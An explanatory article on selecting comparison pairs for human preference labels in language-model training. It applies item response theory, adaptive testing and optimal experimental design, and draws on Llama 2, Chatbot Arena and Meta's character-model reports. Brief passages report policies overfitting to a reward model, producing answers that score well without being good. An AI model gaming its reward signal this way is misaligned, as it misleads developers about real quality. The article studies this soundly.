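# Choosing which answers people compare, so that preference labels stay informative as AI models improve

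## Preference labels and why comparisons get harder as models improve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn language from very large amounts of text. Much of what makes them usable as assistants comes from later training on human judgments. In a common form of this training, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands or millions of these choices and use them to make the model more likely to produce the kind of answer people picked.

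A preference label records which of two answers a person, called the labeler, chose. The two answers form a comparison pair, and someone has to decide which answers to pair. With a weak model, almost any pair will do, because one answer is often visibly worse. With a strong model, both answers may be good, or both may be too long and technical to judge quickly, and the labeler's choice may then do little to improve the model. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

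### How a choice between two answers trains a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard process into three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a model on prompts with good human-written answers. Labelers then compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their labels to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers with high scores. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because there is rarely a single correct answer for qualities like tone. In the survey's running example, someone asks who the South African president is. An older model replies "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that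 political positions change. The labeler prefers GPT-4's answer, which is an easier choice than most pairs from current models present.

The two answers can come from a single model, because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so its answers vary between runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. A labeler wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model answered it at varying temperatures to produce diverse answers. The labeler had to choose one and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

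The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to people's choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

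The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a choice rate of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. A pair with a gap close to 0 is a near-tie, and a pair with a gap so large that one answer should win almost every time is a wide-gap pair. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the choice rates, so the labels can show how good an answer is relative to others but not whether it is good in absolute terms.

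Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 3 points above the other, the penalty is about 0.05. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores were equal, and about 3.05 if the chosen answer scored 3 points lower.

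A developer can use the reward model in more than one way. For the first versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta sampled several answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the policy on it. Later it added proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Such algorithms maximize the average score minus a penalty for how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate, and unrestrained optimization tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

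Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues set out, the penalized objective has a best policy whose form is known: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

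r(answer) = β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so subtracting their scores cancels the last term and leaves a reward gap computed entirely from the policy's probabilities. The developer puts that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the labels. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, a gap of 1 means that training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the other by a factor of about 22,000. Spread over an answer of a few hundred words, that is a small change per word. DPO is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues think a separate reward model can still be better when the main concern is getting the most from each label.

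### Cheap answers, costly labels

Preference labels are scarce. A model can write thirty answers to a prompt in seconds, and thirty answers make 435 possible pairs. For each pair, a labeler has to read both answers, perhaps check some facts, and decide which is better. No developer can pay to label every pair, so developers have to choose which ones to label.

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of pairs as a problem of experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to take. Each new pair can depend on the labels so far, and the developer can also choose whom to ask. The simplest policy is to draw pairs from the pool at random, and a more complex method has to improve on this by enough to justify its extra computation. For Llama 2, Meta used a mild form of selection by deliberately taking the two answers from different model variants. The aim was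 variety, and the team did not try to estimate how informative a given label would be.

### What happened to the labels at Meta

The Llama 2 record is old but unusually detailed. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Over time, the share of pairs that labelers rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose steeply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better models supplying the answers in each batch, which made it hard for labelers to choose between two good ones. Because the batches also grew, about 45% of all the labels came from the last three, when the answers were closest in quality.

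Better models may be only part of the explanation. Labelers moved from simple prompts to more complex ones, which the team called a curriculum, and Meta kept adding new labelers. The average comparison, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer text takes more effort to judge whatever its quality, so some of those "unsure" ratings could reflect the effort of reading rather than how close the answers were.

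The reward model did poorly on these pairs. On Meta's helpfulness test set, it agreed with the labeler on 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would get 50%. The drop shouldn't be attributed entirely to the reward model, because if the labeler was choosing almost at random, no model could have reliably predicted the choice.

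There is some direct evidence that labelers choose almost at random when two answers are close. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. When they had first called one answer "much better", they picked the same answer again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The experiment had 75 comparisons in all, so the difference could be luck, but the researchers dropped the "slightly better" pairs from their tests because of it.

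Meta made a similar choice for Llama 3, the next generation. As the model improved from round to round, the company had labelers write more complex prompts, aimed at areas where the model still lagged. It also asked them to edit the winning answer to improve it, producing a third answer that should be better than both originals. Meta trained only on pairs whose winner the labeler had rated "better" or "significantly better". It discarded the labels for closer pairs, which took labeler time like any others. A method that could identify those pairs beforehand would have saved the money spent on labeling them, provided Meta was right that training on them would help little.

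*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report from the same company, shows a different difficulty. It covers 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Labelers compared answers by how engaging they were, and the team retrained its reward model whenever a new batch of labels came in. The table gives the share of labels that each reward model predicted correctly, first on the newest batch in its training data and then on the next batch, which it was not trained on. Labelers read a finished conversation in "static" chats and held the conversation themselves in "interactive" ones.

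| Newest batch in training | Static, that batch | Static, next batch | Interactive, that batch | Interactive, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| 18 November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | – | 66.9% | – |

On interactive chats, a reward model about a month old was barely better than guessing. Nie and colleagues suspect that the interactive data shifted more from batch to batch or was simply harder. The results show how quickly labels go stale, but not that comparisons get harder over time, since accuracy on the unseen batch was, if anything, higher at the end. Touvron and colleagues had already warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Developers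 therefore need fresh labels for each improved model, whose answers may be closer together than those labeled before.

Relying on a reward model to judge answers unlike those in its labels can make the trained model worse. For the twelfth version of the character model, one of the team's reward models scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a live test with users. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards tried to keep such win rates below 65%.

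A separate test in the same work shows how noisy a single label is. Three labelers judged each pair, and training improved the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on the pairs where all three agreed. Accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% with or without training when measured against the choice of one labeler picked at random, so a developer with only single labels to test on would have seen almost no progress.

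### Voters whose standards rose

Models on Chatbot Arena improved between May 2023 and August 2024, but visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the start. On this public website, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Over the same period, the average rating of the models on the site rose by about 245 points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A typical model from the end of the period would score about 78% against a typical one from the start. If improving models simply made all answers acceptable, the share of "both are bad" votes should have fallen.

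To find out why, Chen and colleagues analyzed the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was similar when they followed individual voters over time, and it persisted when they controlled for prompt difficulty, prompt language and changes to the website. The most natural reading is that people got used to better AI and judged the old models more harshly. The data cannot distinguish higher standards from closer reading, since either would make a voter reject more answers.

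The share of ties, by contrast, stayed flat. When voters picked a winner, they chose the higher-rated model 66.7% of the time. That share dipped in 2023, when there were few votes, then showed no trend through 2024. So voters could still rank two models, even as they grew less satisfied with both.

This is compatible with the Llama 2 record, because the Arena study held the two models, and therefore the quality gap between them, fixed, whereas a developer compares variants of its newest model during training, and the gap between those can shrink. The study suggests that people can still see a difference of a given size, at least between the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's. It gives no evidence of how large the differences will be. Even on the Arena, the share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points a month as "both are bad" votes replaced them, and a vote without a winner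 cannot train a reward model in the usual way. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring people to choose the better answer and asking them separately whether each answer is acceptable.

### Why people split

A tie is also weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems, because two models of quite different strength can both name the capital of France. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that ties on sites like the Arena were 37% more likely for very easy prompts and 35% more likely for highly objective ones.

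When several labelers split evenly on a pair of answers, there are at least three possible reasons. The answers may be equally good, so each label is close to random. The labelers may have firm but opposing preferences. Or one answer may be better but the labelers can't tell which, a problem that becomes more serious once models know more than the people judging them.

The Bradley-Terry model, with one score per answer, represents all three as a reward gap near zero. Better records would help somewhat to tell them apart. For example, if a person reverses their own choice after three days, differences in taste between people can't be the cause. But the usual labels do not record the reason for a choice, and Llama 2's rating scale obscured it further. Labelers had to tick "negligibly better / unsure" both when they found two answers equally good and when they had no idea which was better.

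## What adaptive testing says about matching questions to ability

Exam designers dealt with a similar problem decades ago. An able student gets nearly every easy question right and a weak student can only guess at hard ones, so neither set of answers reveals much about the student's ability. An adaptive test therefore chooses each question to suit the person taking it. The theory behind such tests gives exact rules for which question to ask next, and its simplest formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. To use those rules for preference labels, a developer first has to decide what counts as the test taker and the question. There is more than one reasonable way to do that, and the choice changes which pairs look worth labeling.

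### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory describes how the chance of a right answer depends on the person and on the question, which testing specialists call an item. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the simplest version in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, both on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises with ability along the Bradley-Terry curve, with θ − b in place of the reward gap.

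Some items separate people more sharply than others, so the two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter a, which multiplies θ − b. On an item with a = 1, a person one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time and a person one unit above it 73%. With a = 3, the same two people succeed 5% and 95% of the time, so a single answer distinguishes them much more reliably.

In both models the chance of success falls to zero for a weak enough person. That is wrong for multiple choice, where someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right. The three-parameter model adds this success rate as a guessing floor c:

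P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25, and with two it is 0.5.

### Why a coin-flip question is worth the most

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down the person's ability. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, give the information from one item as

I(θ) = (slope of P at θ)² / (P × (1 − P))

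The slope is the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability. If the slope is zero, a slightly more able person would do no better on the item, so the answer cannot be used to distinguish two people who differ slightly in ability. The denominator is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, which acts as noise.

In the Rasch model the slope happens to equal P × (1 − P). Squaring it and dividing by the same quantity leaves

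I(θ) = P × (1 − P)

A question's information is largest when P is 50%, where it equals 0.25. It drops to 0.20 at a success rate of 73% and to 0.05 at 95%. The noise is also greatest at 50%, but the formula squares the slope, so the steep slope there outweighs the noise.

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. A hundred items perfectly matched to the person's ability give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items that the person gets right 95% of the time give a standard error of about 0.47, and the test would need about 550 such items to bring it down to 0.2.

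With discrimination a, the information becomes a² × P × (1 − P), so doubling the discrimination quadruples the information from a well-matched item. But a highly discriminating item gives little information when it is far from the person's ability. An item with a = 3 gives 2.25 when it matches the person's ability but only 0.02 when it misses by two units, where an item with a = 1 still gives 0.10. Chang and Ying construct an extreme case in which a test uses more and more discriminating items from the start. After a run of unlucky early answers, its estimate can stay wrong no matter how many items follow. They advise using less discriminating items early, while the estimate is rough, and saving the more discriminating ones for later.

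### The adaptive loop

The psychometrician Frederic Lord worked out adaptive testing in the early 1970s. The procedure estimates a test taker's ability, picks the question that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate based on the answer, and repeats until a stopping rule applies.

Suppose a Rasch test opens with an item of difficulty 0, and the person gets it right. A perfect record fits any high ability, so there is no finite best estimate yet, and the next item is harder, with difficulty 1. The person misses it. The best estimate is now 0.5, the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, one out of two, so the next item has difficulty 0.5. A right answer moves the estimate up to 1.22, and a miss on an item of that difficulty brings it back to 0.68. After four items the standard error is still about 1, so the test needs many more items.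 Chang and Ying prove that, given a Rasch item bank with every difficulty in it, this procedure eventually measures ability as precisely as a test designed by someone who knew the person's ability from the start.

The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, is a large adaptive test. According to the *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and looks for an item that the candidate has about a 50% chance of getting right. A strong candidate and a weak one may therefore both miss around half their items, but the strong candidate's items are harder. The exam has 85 to 150 items and usually stops once the computer can place the candidate above or below the passing standard with 95% certainty. A test that produces a score instead of a pass or fail can stop when the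 estimate is precise enough. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this rule in an adaptive method for evaluating language models.

### The same loop on AI models

An adaptive test of an AI model treats the model as the test taker and a benchmark's questions as the items. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ran such tests with six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a right answer and defining ability as how safely a model tends to behave. In each trial they set ten models aside, estimated every prompt's difficulty and discrimination from the other models' responses, and used the loop to choose prompts for the ten. They then compared the resulting ranking with the full benchmark's, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical.

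On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts gave a correlation of 0.91, against 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 prompts, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random. Spagliardi and colleagues think the gap narrows because the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating prompts. Adaptive selection uses them up early, and a larger random sample includes some of them by chance.

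Random choice did as well or better on two of the other benchmarks. With 17 prompts from HarmBench, it reached 0.92 and the adaptive method reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, random choice passed 0.90 after about 556 of 11,435 questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after 3,000. The team does not fully explain the SafetyBench result. A non-adaptive method that also maximized information, but had to draw questions evenly from four bands of difficulty, reached 0.91 with the same number of questions, so the adaptive method probably did worse partly because its questions were not spread evenly across difficulty levels. Rough calibration may also have contributed, since only 19 models were available to estimate the questions' properties.

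She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested the approach on an AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. A full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. They calibrated the questions on 287 runs from the first four weeks and tried to predict the agent's overall pass rate in 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column is for a fixed set of questions they picked to cover the whole range of difficulty.

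| Questions asked | Random | Adaptive (Rasch) | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 9.79 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 6.46 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

With a small budget, matching questions to ability was worse than choosing them at random. The Rasch model represents ability as a single number, but the agent may be good at one kind of question and bad at another. She and Lin also tried a version with several abilities and a D-optimal design, which chooses each new question to reduce the joint uncertainty about all the abilities as much as possible. This version beat random choice at every budget, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200. So the assumption of a single ability probably caused the poor results in the small tests, rather than the 50% rule.

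Even so, the team deployed the fixed sets. An adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next question, so it can't run questions in parallel as the company's system does. A fixed set also gives every version of the agent the same questions, which makes it easier to see what changed.

### Guessing between two options

The 50% rule assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer gets it wrong. With two options, they guess right half the time, so a test that targets a 50% success rate would keep raising the difficulty until the test taker was purely guessing. The answers would then carry no information about the test taker's ability.

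A floor of 0.5 cuts the information from an item whose difficulty equals the person's ability to a third of what it was without guessing. The success rate on that item is now 75%. The slope is a/8, half its earlier value, because the success rate now ranges only from 50% to 100%. The information is the squared slope divided by 0.75 × 0.25, which comes to 0.083a², compared with 0.25a² without guessing.

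A slightly easier item is better, since it draws fewer lucky guesses. For any floor c, the best difficulty is

b = θ − (1/a) × ln((1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 2)

Chang and Ying take this result from Lord's 1980 textbook. When c = 0, the logarithm is zero and the 50% rule holds. When c = 0.5, ability should exceed difficulty by ln((1 + √5)/2)/a, or about 0.48/a. At that point the person answers correctly about 81% of the time, and the item provides about 0.09a² of information. Even with ideal items, a two-option test therefore needs nearly three times as many questions as a test without guessing for the same precision.

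A poor match also loses more information when the item is too hard than when it is too easy. With a = 1, an item two units too hard, which the person gets right 56% of the time, gives 0.011 units of information. An item two units too easy, with a success rate of 94%, gives 0.049, more than four times as much. Without guessing, the two items would give the same amount. A tester who is unsure of someone's ability should therefore err towards easy questions.

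Real two-choice tests account for the floor. In *ROAR-CAT*, an adaptive reading test, schoolchildren decide whether a string of letters is a real word, and the scoring model fixes the floor at 0.5. Hearing researchers also have a version of the rule, and they call the best loudness for the next sound the "sweetpoint". *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a software toolbox for hearing experiments, defines it as the level that makes the estimate of a listener's threshold least variable.

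### Three ways to treat a comparison as a test

A preference label also records a choice between two options, but whether developers should look for pairs with an 81% success rate depends on what they want the label to measure.

One possibility is to treat an answer as the test taker and its opponent as the item. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) derives the Bradley-Terry model from Rasch's by setting the difficulty of the test equal to the strength of the opponent. A poor answer can lose nearly every comparison, so there is no guessing floor and the 50% rule applies. The most informative opponent for an answer is therefore one with the same score, which is the simplest argument for labeling near-ties.

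Hamilton and colleagues also describe an older derivation by the psychometrician David Andrich, which makes the labeler's standards explicit. Suppose both answers take the same test, such as whether they are good enough for the person reading them, and the labeler picks an answer only when it passes and the other fails. The test's difficulty then cancels out of the formula, leaving the Bradley-Terry model. An answer one unit stronger than the other wins 73% of the decided comparisons, however hard the test is. The difficulty affects only how often there is a decision. Exactly one of these two answers passes 53% of the time if the difficulty is midway between them, but only 16% of the time if it is three units above the weaker answer, because usually both fail. This fits the Chatbot Arena votes fairly well, since visitors there grew stricter without getting worse at ranking two models.

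A developer can also treat the labeler as the test taker and the whole pair as the item. The labeler is right when they pick the better answer, θ is the labeler's ability, and b is the pair's difficulty. A labeler who guesses is right half the time, so the floor is 0.5, and the pairs that best measure a labeler are those they get right about 81% of the time. The developer has to know already which answer is better, so this works only for check questions, which developers mix in with ordinary pairs to see how well people are working. Pairs of equally good answers can't be used, since neither choice is right.

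The figure of 81% also depends on how ability enters the formula. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) includes a model in which the labeler's quality acts as a temperature in the Bradley-Terry formula. At a quality of 1 the labeler's choices follow the formula exactly, and at 0 they are random. If quality multiplies the reward gap in this way, a question with tied answers can't distinguish careful labelers from careless ones, because both would split 50/50 on it. For a labeler with a quality of 1, the most informative check question has a gap of about 2.4, at which the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer about 92% of the time.

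However, developers usually want correct labels more than they want to measure their labelers. Labelers are more likely to be right about pairs they find easier, so there is no reason to stop at 81% or 92% accuracy. But the reward model could have predicted the winner of many of the easiest pairs without a label.

The remaining possibility is to treat the reward model as the thing measured. A simple reward model scores an answer by multiplying each of its features, such as accuracy or politeness, by a weight and adding the results. The weights are unknown, so they take the place of ability. Each pair of answers is an item, and only the difference between the two answers matters. If they differ only in politeness, the label is evidence about the weight on politeness.

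The rule that She and Lin used for an agent with several abilities has the same form here. The value of a pair is P × (1 − P) multiplied by the remaining uncertainty about the features in which the answers differ, where P is the predicted choice rate. An information matrix tracks that uncertainty. A near-tie scores highest on the first factor but may score badly on the second. For example, two paraphrases of the same answer are a 50/50 pair, but the reward model learns almost nothing from them because they barely differ. A pair with a predicted reward gap of 2 has a first factor of only 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a near-tie, but it is still the better choice if the uncertainty about its features is three times as large.

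So "match the difficulty" can mean quite different things for the same pair of answers. Suppose one of two long proofs has a subtle flaw that most labelers miss, so their choices split evenly. If one answer is treated as a test of the other, this pair is ideal. If the labeler is being tested, the pair is far too hard, and the developer should find an expert or drop it. If the developer wants to measure the reward model, the pair looks valuable wherever labels on proofs are scarce, but the labels would teach the model that a flawed proof is as good as a sound one. The advice is reversed for a clearly wrong answer and a good one, both in a language the reward model has rarely seen. A developer following the 50% rule would skip that pair if the good answer is sure to win, but almost any speaker of the language can label it correctly, and the reward model may have a lot to learn from it.

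The calculation has to account for the labeler, because the argument for near-ties assumes that an even split means the answers are equally good.

### Quotas, repeats and pretesting

No large exam chooses items solely by how informative they are. The NCLEX computer first picks the content area that keeps the exam closest to its quotas, then looks for an informative item within it. For registered nurses, drugs and intravenous therapies must make up between 13% and 19% of the exam. The computer also skips any item that a repeat candidate saw in an earlier attempt. Chang and Ying describe another problem, item exposure, in which a selection rule tends to choose the same few items for everyone while many others go unused. They also mention smaller constraints, such as spreading the correct answers about equally over options A to D.

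Most of these have a counterpart in preference labeling. Developers have less reason than exam boards to keep prompts secret, but a rule that selects near-ties could still choose mostly the kinds of prompt where they are common, perhaps poems or small talk, and neglect programming. Setting quotas by topic and language, and applying the rule within each quota, would prevent this. Showing the two answers in random order keeps a labeler's habit of picking the left one from being mistaken for a preference. Limiting how often the same answer appears is also sensible, because a labeler who has already compared it with three others may stop reading it carefully.

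The timing of adaptive exams is harder to copy. An exam can instantly update its estimate of one person's ability, but retraining a large reward model after every label would be slow and expensive, so developers choose pairs in batches. If they just take the highest-scoring pairs, many of them may teach the model the same thing. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper AI evaluation, lists delay as one of the two main drawbacks of adaptive item selection. The other is that each model gets a different test, which makes results harder to compare.

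The biggest difference between adaptive testing and preference comparisons is pretesting. Before an NCLEX item counts towards anyone's result, NCSBN gives it unscored to a large sample of candidates and works out its difficulty from their answers. A comparison pair usually consists of two freshly generated answers that nobody has judged before, and it may receive only one label. Developers therefore have to predict its difficulty and reward gap, typically with a reward model trained on labels for older and weaker answers. Ling and colleagues report that methods built on past models' responses can lose their advantage when new models are much better, so that random sampling remains competitive. A developer who looked for 50/50 pairs with a reward model as outdated as the month-old ones in Meta's interactive character chats would be choosing almost at random, while using more computation than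 random sampling.

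## How much one comparison tells a reward model

How much a label improves a reward model depends on which pair of answers is compared, and a developer can estimate the improvement before paying for the label. The calculation is the same as for an adaptive test, with the reward model's weights in place of the test taker's ability.

### The information in one label

Take a reward model with a single unknown weight, w, on politeness. Answer A is x units more polite than answer B and the two are otherwise alike, so the reward gap is w × x. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap into p, the chance that the labeler prefers A. The slope, meaning the rate at which p rises with w, works out as x × p × (1 − p). Squaring it and dividing by p × (1 − p), as for a test item, gives the Fisher information:

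I(w) = x² × p × (1 − p)

Real answers differ in many features at once, so w and x become lists of numbers with one entry per feature. The information becomes a matrix:

I(w) = p × (1 − p) × x xᵀ

The term x xᵀ, called an outer product, is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of x times the j-th. To combine separate labels, we add their matrices. With enough labels, the inverse of this sum is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so the diagonal entries of the inverse approximate the weights' squared standard errors.

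In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) base a method for choosing pairs on this matrix. They illustrate the factor p × (1 − p) with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The outer product is larger for pairs whose answers are further apart in their features. The two factors conflict because answers that differ a lot usually differ in quality too, which makes the choice predictable and p × (1 − p) small.

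### When a 50/50 pair is the best one

With one feature, the conflict has an exact solution. The table shows how much information one label gives when the weight on politeness is 1, which makes the reward gap equal to the difference in politeness.

| Difference in politeness | A wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
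| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The coin-flip pair gives no information about the weight on politeness, because its two answers are equally polite and the labeler would split 50/50 whatever the weight was. The information peaks where the gap times (2p − 1) equals 2, at a gap of about 2.4 and a win rate p of about 92%. Check questions that measure a labeler's quality have the same optimum, because in both cases the unknown number multiplies a difference that the developer can choose.

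The 50% rule holds again if the difference in politeness is fixed and something else can vary. Suppose A is always one unit more polite, B is more accurate by an adjustable amount, and the developer already knows how much accuracy is worth. Then x² is always 1, so the information is p × (1 − p). The best pair is therefore one where p is 50%, which happens when B's extra accuracy exactly makes up for its bluntness. A Rasch test has the same structure, because one more unit of ability always raises θ − b by one, and the examiner adjusts the difficulty b, which pretesting has already measured.

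The testing rule applies when a developer can bring the gap to zero without making the answers more alike. It fails when a near-tie requires comparing answers that hardly differ, such as paraphrases. The ideal pair has large differences that cancel. If A is four units more polite and B is better on accuracy by the same amount, the choice is 50/50 and the label gives 16 × 0.25 = 4 units of information about the weight on politeness, nine times as much as the best pair that differs in politeness alone.

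Aiming for 92% also requires a guess at the weight, and guessing too low loses more information than guessing too high by the same factor. If the true weight is three times the guess, the gap is 7.2 instead of 2.4, and the label gives only 9% of the information it could have. If the true weight is a third of the guess, the gap is 0.8 and the label still gives 31%. A developer who is unsure of the weight should therefore choose a somewhat smaller difference than the formula gives.

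### Scoring a whole set of pairs

When there are several weights to estimate, a set of labels can give a good estimate of one and a poor estimate of another, so the developer needs a way to turn the information matrix into a single score. The theory of experimental design offers several ways to do this, named by letters.

- A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. This makes the region of plausible weights as small in volume as possible.
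- An A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the variances of the weights.
- A G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of any prediction the developer cares about, such as the reward gap of a candidate pair.

Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and politeness, with weights currently estimated at 2 and 1. The pool contains four kinds of pairs. In accuracy pairs, answer A is one unit more accurate and should win 88% of the time. In politeness pairs, A is one unit more polite and should win 73% of the time. In trade-off pairs, A is one unit more accurate but two units less polite, so each answer should win half the time. Paraphrase pairs are also ties, but their differences in accuracy and politeness are a tenth as large as those in the trade-off pairs.

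For a trade-off pair, x is (1, −2), so the outer product has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4). Multiplying by 0.25 gives rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). An accuracy pair adds only to the top left entry, by 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. If the developer buys 100 labels of each kind, the total has rows (35.5, −50) and (−50, 100). Its determinant is 35.5 × 100 − 50 × 50, or about 1,050. The table compares this with other ways to allocate 200 labels.

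| 100 labels each on | Determinant (D, higher is better) | Sum of variances (A, lower is better) | Largest variance of a predicted gap (G, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and trade-off pairs | 1,050 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Politeness and trade-off pairs | 492 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and politeness pairs | 206 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Trade-off and paraphrase pairs | 0 | infinite | infinite |

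The first option is best by all three criteria, but the second-best depends on the criterion. The last row shows the result of labeling only 50/50 pairs. Its determinant is zero because all its differences point in the same direction. A developer can learn from these labels that a unit of accuracy is worth two units of politeness, but not how much either matters, because weights of 2 and 1 predict a tie on every pair, and so do weights of 20 and 10.

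The example also needs no politeness pairs, which can be checked with a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it for ordinary linear measurements, where a design that maximizes the determinant (D-optimal) also minimizes the largest prediction variance (G-optimal). For preference labels, the test multiplies each candidate's p × (1 − p) by the variance of its predicted gap and by the total number of labels. If no result exceeds the number of weights, no other way of dividing up the labels would give a larger determinant. The example has two weights, and when the labels are split evenly between accuracy and trade-off pairs, the result is exactly 2 for both of those kinds and 1.3 for politeness pairs.

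Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality for practical reasons. Unlike A-optimality, it avoids inverting the information matrix, and unlike G-optimality, it doesn't require the developer to specify in advance which predictions matter. Its choice of pairs also stays the same when features are measured in different units, whereas A-optimality's sum of variances depends on the units. That matters for a neural reward model, whose internal features have no natural scale. None of the three criteria measures how good the trained policy will be, which is the criterion in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026).

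### The best pairs depend on the unknown weights

The example assumed that the weights were known, but the labels are collected to estimate them. If the true weights are 4 on accuracy and 0.5 on politeness, the trade-off pairs are no longer ties. The more accurate answer wins 95% of them and 98% of the accuracy pairs. The determinant becomes 106 for politeness and trade-off pairs and 42 for accuracy and politeness pairs. Accuracy and trade-off pairs, which looked like the best combination, are now the worst, with a determinant of 32.

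Statisticians therefore call such designs locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed set of weights. The most direct remedy is to choose pairs as if the current estimates were correct, then re-estimate the weights after each batch of labels. Adaptive exams work the same way, and both methods are weak early on, when the estimates are poor. A more cautious developer can look for a design that does reasonably well whatever the weights are.

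In the classical Bradley-Terry setting, each item has its own score and there are no shared features. The difference vector for a pair is +1 for one item, −1 for its opponent and 0 for the rest. Its size is the same for every pair, so comparing similar items doesn't shrink it. Near-ties are therefore the most informative pairs, provided that the comparisons connect all the items, directly or indirectly.

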